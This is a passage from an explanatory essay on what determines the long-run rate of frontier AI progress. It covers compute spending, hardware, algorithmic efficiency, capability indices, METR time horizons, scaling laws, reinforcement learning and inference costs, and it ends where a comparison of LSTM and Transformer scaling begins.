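# What determines the long-run rate of frontier AI progress

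## What is the rate of frontier AI progress, and what produces it?

Frontier AI progress is the improvement over time in what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do. A frontier model is one of the best such models that exist at a given date. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models and have improved them partly by using more compute and partly by finding methods that use compute more efficiently.

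Compute means an amount of calculation, and by extension the chips that perform it. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text or solves problems well. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, mostly in trial runs that customers don't see. Inference compute runs the trained model, and much of it serves customers. All three uses draw on the same chips. A popular product brings in money for more chips, but serving its customers leaves fewer of them free for research. The balance could shift a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, says that a large part of the compute added over the next decade may go to AI research and simulations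 instead of to serving models.

### The growth identity

Counting FLOP alone misses the better methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's method matches last year's result with a third of the calculation, each FLOP now does the work of three. Effective compute takes this into account: it is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Its growth over a year splits into three factors:

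growth of effective compute = growth of spending × growth of FLOP per dollar × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Each term is this year's value divided by last year's, so a term equal to 1 means no growth.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, supply a set of figures to work with. They let FLOP per dollar grow 1.4 times a year, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For algorithmic efficiency they use 2.8, a doubling roughly every eight months. Their spending figure is 3.57, and the product is

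3.57 × 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 14

At 14 times a year, effective compute grows almost 200-fold in two years. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 48% of the growth, algorithms for 39% and hardware for 13%.

These inputs are old. The algorithmic figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. Gundlach and colleagues inferred the spending figure from an earlier finding that the compute used to train deep learning models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, which they divided by the hardware figure. If the true hardware figure were 1.6, the spending figure would be proportionally lower and the product would still be 14.

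More recent estimates are similar. Genewein and colleagues multiply factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. They report that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, a little below the older fivefold estimate. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would double their unrounded total to 22.5. Most of the difference between these totals therefore comes from the algorithmic term, which researchers dispute.

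Forecasting with the product of the three factors also assumes that each can change while the others stay fixed, which is probably false. As a description of past progress, the formula holds whatever caused what, provided all the terms describe the same models in the same years (here they don't quite). But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, and compute costs money, so a stall in spending could slow algorithmic progress too. Much algorithmic progress also seems to save more compute in large models than in small ones, a finding that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Part of the gain attributed to algorithms in the formula would then depend on somebody paying for the large models.

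The formula omits inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more compute while it works out an answer. A model that reasons for longer can score higher with no change in its training compute, so for a while capability can rise faster than effective compute would suggest.

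### Capability on the Epoch index

Effective compute is an input, so seeing its effect requires measuring capability. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) do this badly over long periods, because models go from failing nearly every question to solving nearly every question within a few years. The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

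Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one two units better 88%. The team then searched for the values that best fit 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that never sat the same test become comparable through the chain of tests they share with others.

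Although the fit uses neither dates nor compute, the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data to December 2025, reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before. At that rate, a year's progress is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A later Epoch estimate, using data to September 2026, is similar, at 14 points a year since September 2024.

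AI progress may already have sped up at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there in the autumn of 2026 with access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. In the growth identity, the extra speed has to come from the algorithmic term or from something the identity leaves out.

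There are reasons to be cautious about this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger, and that an index built on easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement. The acceleration also depends on models the public can't use. The commentator Zvi accepts METR's finding but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one sudden step and no change in the underlying rate.

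### Capability as a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is expressed in hours instead of points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a stated reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's working time, not the model's. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter.

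METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each model on every task around eight times. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a logistic curve (the same S-shape as above) for each model, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half.

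*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, using a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Other recent estimates are about four months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month doubling time by 8, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17.

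The newest time horizons are also the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. The original tasks took humans from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results either way can move the crossing point by many hours.

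METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

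*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks through to the final numbers. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

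Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time fitted from 3 minutes to 5 hours averages easy doublings with hard ones.

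Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart and from the Epoch index badly overstate what AI does in real research, where tasks are messier. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his claim about the level of performance. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which would put the 50% horizon for that work at a few hours at most.

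The same figures are less helpful to him on growth. In March the agents had managed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they managed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They were doing better on tasks twice as long, so by that reading the horizon more than doubled in seven months. (Naam's complaint about slow growth concerns the 80% level, where the standard is stricter.)

### Why one trend is straight and the other exponential

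The index rises by roughly the same number of points each year, while the horizon multiplies. The growth patterns differ because the two measures relate differently to compute, so both are consistent with the same speed of progress.

Fogelson and colleagues explain that the index rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Because compute has been growing exponentially, its logarithm has grown linearly, and the index has risen by a steady number of points a year.

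For the horizon they use a simple model of a long task. Suppose the task has n steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to one half and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

An AI agent with an error rate of 1% per step can complete about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half. At an error rate of 0.5%, it can complete about 138. A seemingly trivial gain in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.5%, therefore doubles the agent's horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. Error rates tend to fall by a constant proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, so if compute grows exponentially, error rates keep halving at regular intervals and the horizon keeps doubling. This calculation is oversimplified because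 it ignores real agents' ability to notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it does explain why the horizon grows exponentially.

If this account is right, the index should track the logarithm of the horizon, and Ho and colleagues found that it does fairly well. A straight-line fit between the two had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation. By their formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year, or doubles it roughly every four months. The two measures give about the same rate of progress in different units.

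Neither set of units is the natural one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If this is right, and the case is strong, the claim that AI is improving exponentially partly reflects the choice of scale. It is safer to infer that something about the inputs has changed when scores on a fixed set of tasks depart from their own past trend.

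### Three meanings of "returns"

Arguments about whether investment in AI is running into diminishing returns often go wrong because the word covers three different quantities.

Returns to compute are the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute. On the Epoch index, increasing compute from one unit to ten adds about as many points as increasing it from ten to a hundred. Returns per tenfold increase are therefore steady, even though the points gained per extra dollar fall sharply.

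Financial returns are the revenue or profit that a company earns on the money it spends on AI. They needn't follow returns to compute. A small gain in reliability can make a product sellable for the first time. Competitors can also match a large gain within months, leaving the company that made it with little extra revenue. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending can keep growing exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it. Revenue has grown fast enough so far.

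Returns to research effort are the gain in algorithmic efficiency from a given percentage increase in research inputs, such as researchers' time and experimental compute. If that gain shrinks as the easier ideas run out, a developer must increase its inputs by a larger percentage each year to keep efficiency improving at the same rate.

In the growth identity, financial returns determine how long the spending term can stay large, and returns to research effort determine the algorithmic term. Returns to compute matter at the next step, when effective compute turns into capability. A company could therefore have excellent sales while its researchers run short of ideas, or the reverse.

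### When the long run begins

The long run begins when developers finish the data centers they are now building. Until then, compute growth is largely settled, barring cancellations, because companies have already committed the money. Genewein and colleagues think the recent pace might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade. At their cautious rate, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold by then. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a continuation and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030.

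Beyond that point, spending growth looks the most likely of the three terms to slow. Growth of 3.57 times a year multiplies a budget by more than 160 in four years, which no company can repeat many times. If spending held level while the other two terms kept their pace, effective compute would grow by 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.9 times a year, instead of 14. With Genewein and colleagues' figures, it would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a half and two thirds of the former speed, so an index that had been gaining 15 points a year would gain 8 or 9. These estimates assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate even when compute for experiments grows more slowly, so the slowdown could be larger.

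## How much capability does more compute buy?

Most of what researchers know about returns to compute comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its compute, size and data. Performance here usually means loss, the model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues use this version:

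L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would often guess the next word wrong. The rest, 1070 × C^(−0.155), is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The 1070 sets its scale, and the exponent, 0.155, determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Multiplying the compute C by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70, a reduction of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times the compute. The formula predicts a total loss of 1.843 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.800 for 10²⁶ and 1.770 for 10²⁷, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

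The formula was fitted to data and could fail outside the range of that data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such formulas as local models whose slope differs from one setting to another. The formula used here originated in a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. It assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between a bigger model and more text.

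Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the three fits in Hoffmann's study in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The reported error margins were also implausibly narrow, because margins that small would have required over 600,000 experiments and Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with the other two. Published values of the exponent range from 0.155, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, to 0.178, at which it takes about 50 times.

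The best way to divide compute between model size and training data is less certain at frontier scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) made several changes to the original analysis and found that its recommendation still held. But *Skaling* (2026) adds an interaction between model size and data to the formula, and its best ratio of text to model size at frontier scale differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Developers can't afford many test runs at that scale, so they have to rely on one formula or the other.

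### The older exponent

OpenAI's early scaling strategy rested on a different number, the compute exponent of 0.057 reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that loss fell smoothly as compute, data and model size grew. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes only 12% of the loss, and halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute.

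Kaplan's 12% can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 30%, because the two exponents measure different things. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the 12% applies to the whole loss. Chinchilla's 30% applies only to the reducible part, and between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP it lowers the whole loss by about 2%. At large scale, then, Chinchilla's formula predicts less improvement than Kaplan's. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that the rest of the gap arose because Kaplan used smaller models and left part of each model out of the compute count. Once they adjusted for these differences, the two studies roughly agreed.

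### From loss to useful work

Customers pay for what a model can do, which can change a lot with a small drop in loss. On one common test, GPT-3's loss was 4.36, about a sixth lower than GPT-2's 5.16, yet GPT-3 could do much that GPT-2 couldn't. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities improve whenever loss falls, but not in proportion to it. Scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

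Gains near the top of such a curve can look discouragingly expensive. In an older report, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. Reaching 80% would take a billion dollars, and 90% would take a trillion. Record scores had already passed those figures when the report came out, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

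The picture changes when the measure is the length of task a model can finish. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles that length, as the previous section explained. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the horizon H at any success rate s, where p is the chance of getting each step right:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model needs 91.7% accuracy per step to complete 8-step tasks half the time, 95.8% for 16 steps and 97.9% for 32. Each doubling of this horizon requires about half the accuracy gain of the previous doubling, so exponential growth in compute can keep the horizon growing exponentially even though each extra FLOP reduces error by less than the last.

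The scaling law alone, however, would make that growth slow. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon only 1.4-fold. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the horizon would grow about 1.5-fold a year, whereas METR's doubling times imply at least 3.3-fold. So errors on the tasks METR uses must be falling much faster than errors in predicting text, or models must be gaining from something besides training on text.

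Sinha's team found evidence for the second possibility. They gave models a list assigning numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly every model got the first step right, but even the best model in the first group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign of shrinking gains, although the team tested at most four sizes from any one family. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later answers got worse, and making the model bigger didn't help.

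Letting the model reason before it answered helped far more than increasing its size. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. These gains require more inference compute on every use.

### Ord's case that returns are poor

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox*. Graphs of scaling laws use logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes a very shallow slope look like steady progress. With an exponent near 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, needing that much more input for each clear improvement would be seen as a sign of failure.

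Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by some factor but don't change the exponent. This is the most doubtful step in his argument, because if algorithmic gains are larger in larger models, as Fogelson and colleagues report, then they change the exponent too.

Ord doesn't conclude that companies were foolish to scale, since their budgets started so low that they could grow thousands of times over, and the possible reward was enormous. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online debate about his essays, he predicts that scaling's contribution to AI progress will roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He allows that a new way of using compute could arrive in time to prevent this.

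Some of Ord's critics object that loss is the wrong measure. Ben West pointed to OpenAI charts showing that compute and revenue had both tripled each year, so the models' value seemed to keep up with their cost. Ord replied that the causation probably runs largely the other way, since a company with more revenue can afford more compute. He is probably right that the charts are weak evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if revenue rose exactly in proportion to compute while the industry was changing how it trained and ran its models.

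### What reinforcement learning buys

Until about 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts many problems, usually in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, and training makes the successful methods more likely. This is the main way developers produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

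Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on finding out how the gains grow. The curve they fitted is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid raises the model from 50% to 91% of the possible gain. Another tenfold increase raises it only to 99%.

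In the longest training run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some of the flattening comes from the measure, since no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems.

Ord has tried to compare the gains from scaling reinforcement learning with those from scaling inference, using two charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

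Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the 10,000 figure. Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. The recipe developed by Khatri's team gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard method did, though at a much smaller scale than o1. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra inference compute often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does.

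Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first, even with poor returns, because it started from so little compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In February 2026, Ord thought developers had about one more tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning matched pre-training.

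### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, improved on GPT-4.5 by about a year's worth of progress on Epoch's scale, yet it probably used less training compute. Previously, each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend.

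Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to the relative costs of pre-training and post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Developers had been spending around 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

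According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the problems to train on. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, and Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final training run didn't make the model cheaper to develop.

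Epoch AI didn't expect the reduction in training compute to last. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a pace that would soon make it the largest part of total training compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Whether inference costs are a lasting burden

A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If recent progress comes mostly from running models longer on each query, the best results could become too expensive to be practical.

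Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses a METR chart of performance against cost to calculate hourly rates for AI models, dividing the cost of a task by the time a human would need for it. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete with a 50% success rate, it cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord warns that he had few models to compare and that the OpenAI prices may be too high. Fogelson and colleagues also see sharply diminishing returns from using more inference compute to extend the length of tasks models can complete.

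Some of the growth in cost is harmless. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks take more work, whether a human or a machine does them. Rising costs are a problem only if they rise as a fraction of what a human would charge. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but its charts use invented, illustrative data. Ord's hourly rates, which are already adjusted for task length, are evidence against this view. Better cost data would help resolve the question more than further argument would.

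Epoch AI replies that after a capability first appears, the cost of matching it has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, as chips improve and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of words) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, another model needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI concedes that smaller models can be brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

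The two positions are compatible. If an AI system first does a job at ten times the human price, costs falling at Epoch AI's rate would bring it down to the human price in 12 to 17 months. High costs would therefore delay AI's use in any given job, not prevent it. They could remain a burden at the frontier, because each new capability may arrive at a price few customers will pay. Useful work would then trail the headline results by a year or more.

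### Running out of text

Chinchilla-style scaling needs data as well as compute. The best ratio of text to model size stays roughly constant, so 100 times the compute should go to a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with figures for 2024) estimates when the text would run out. It puts the part of the web that search engines index at about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After adjusting for the removal of poor text, which shrinks the stock, and for training on the same text several times, which stretches it, the paper estimates about 400 trillion usable tokens.

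The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 50 times the compute GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend. The shift to reinforcement learning has probably delayed that date, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. High-quality text could still run short before text in general, so Ord expects pre-training to take a smaller share of compute.

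Synthetic data, which AI models write, is one substitute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized open models, Google's Gemma and a Qwen model, on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma then did worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model, which had more in common with its teacher, did worse on many tasks but better on some involving knowledge and planning. Plentiful synthetic data can therefore still harm a model that it doesn't suit.

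Reinforcement learning needs far less text. Khatri's team reused the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems throughout its experiments. But reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and Epoch AI lists the time needed to build them as one limit on how fast post-training can grow. The variety of tasks matters as well as the number. When Cheng's team used reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but not all of its other skills.

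Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it quicker to find answers it could already produce. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024, as though they now relied on fewer methods. On one planning task, however, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Across their wider sample, about one answer in eight used a method that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

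These models were small by frontier standards, and gains may spread more widely for a developer with thousands of varied environments. Otherwise, extra compute will continue to produce progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but much less in work that takes an expert weeks to judge.

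## How fast do algorithms improve, and does that depend on compute?

Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same result. In an early example from image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The comparison is harder for language models because nobody trains a 2019 method with a 2025 budget to see how well it performs. Researchers mostly work from the models that companies happened to release. They need each model's release date, test scores and training compute, and companies often keep the compute secret.

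The word "algorithmic" is also too narrow, because anything that lets a developer reach the same score with less training compute counts towards the gain, including better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

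Many forecasts have assumed a gain of about threefold a year. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which found a total gain of about 22,000-fold in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho now has doubts about the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he reports that newer data give a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

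Ho and colleagues tried a different approach, using the capability scale behind the Epoch index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability gained from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they needed models that shared a method but differed in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

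e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and about 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowered the gain to between 2.7 and 3.5. This estimate is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

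The highest estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. This minimum falls 57-fold a year by a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold by the median.

The trends for single levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 a year, so the average isn't very reliable. The 30,000 comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and methods didn't improve tenfold in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another large model lowers the average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16.

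Even 16 is the wrong number for the growth identity, because the MIRI analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can use less compute to match what a larger model has already done. These developers can train a small model to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation, which the first developer could not do. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation helps much less at the frontier, where there is no better model to imitate.

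The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study ends before reasoning models existed. MIRI's analysis includes them and uses their scores at the highest effort, but it counts only training compute, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns that even similar estimates can measure different things. Of three well-known estimates of 3 or 4 times a year, two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

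Ho's own best guess, covering all stages of training, is a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a lower figure of 2- to 5-fold per year. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of several-fold per year.

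### Gains that grow with compute

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. That assumption makes the estimates of fast progress hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10 times a year, the later model should be nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common.

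In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by training models with old and new methods side by side. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a small modern language model at a time with an older version. Most components mattered little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing the point at which the model rescales its internal numbers. A newer way of representing each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and changes to the schedule that controls how fast the model learns gave less than 5%.

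Multiplying all the separate gains, including the change from the older architecture, predicts that the modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as the old one, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because nothing else fits it. Swapping one part at a time makes each part look more important than it was, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers will overstate progress.

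A gain of 7.9 is also far below 22,000. Including published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, such as better text, raises the total at this small scale to about 76. The team then asked whether the gain grows with compute.

They compared two architectures. The LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reads text in order and carries a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all frontier models since, lets the model relate each word directly to all the earlier ones. The team trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

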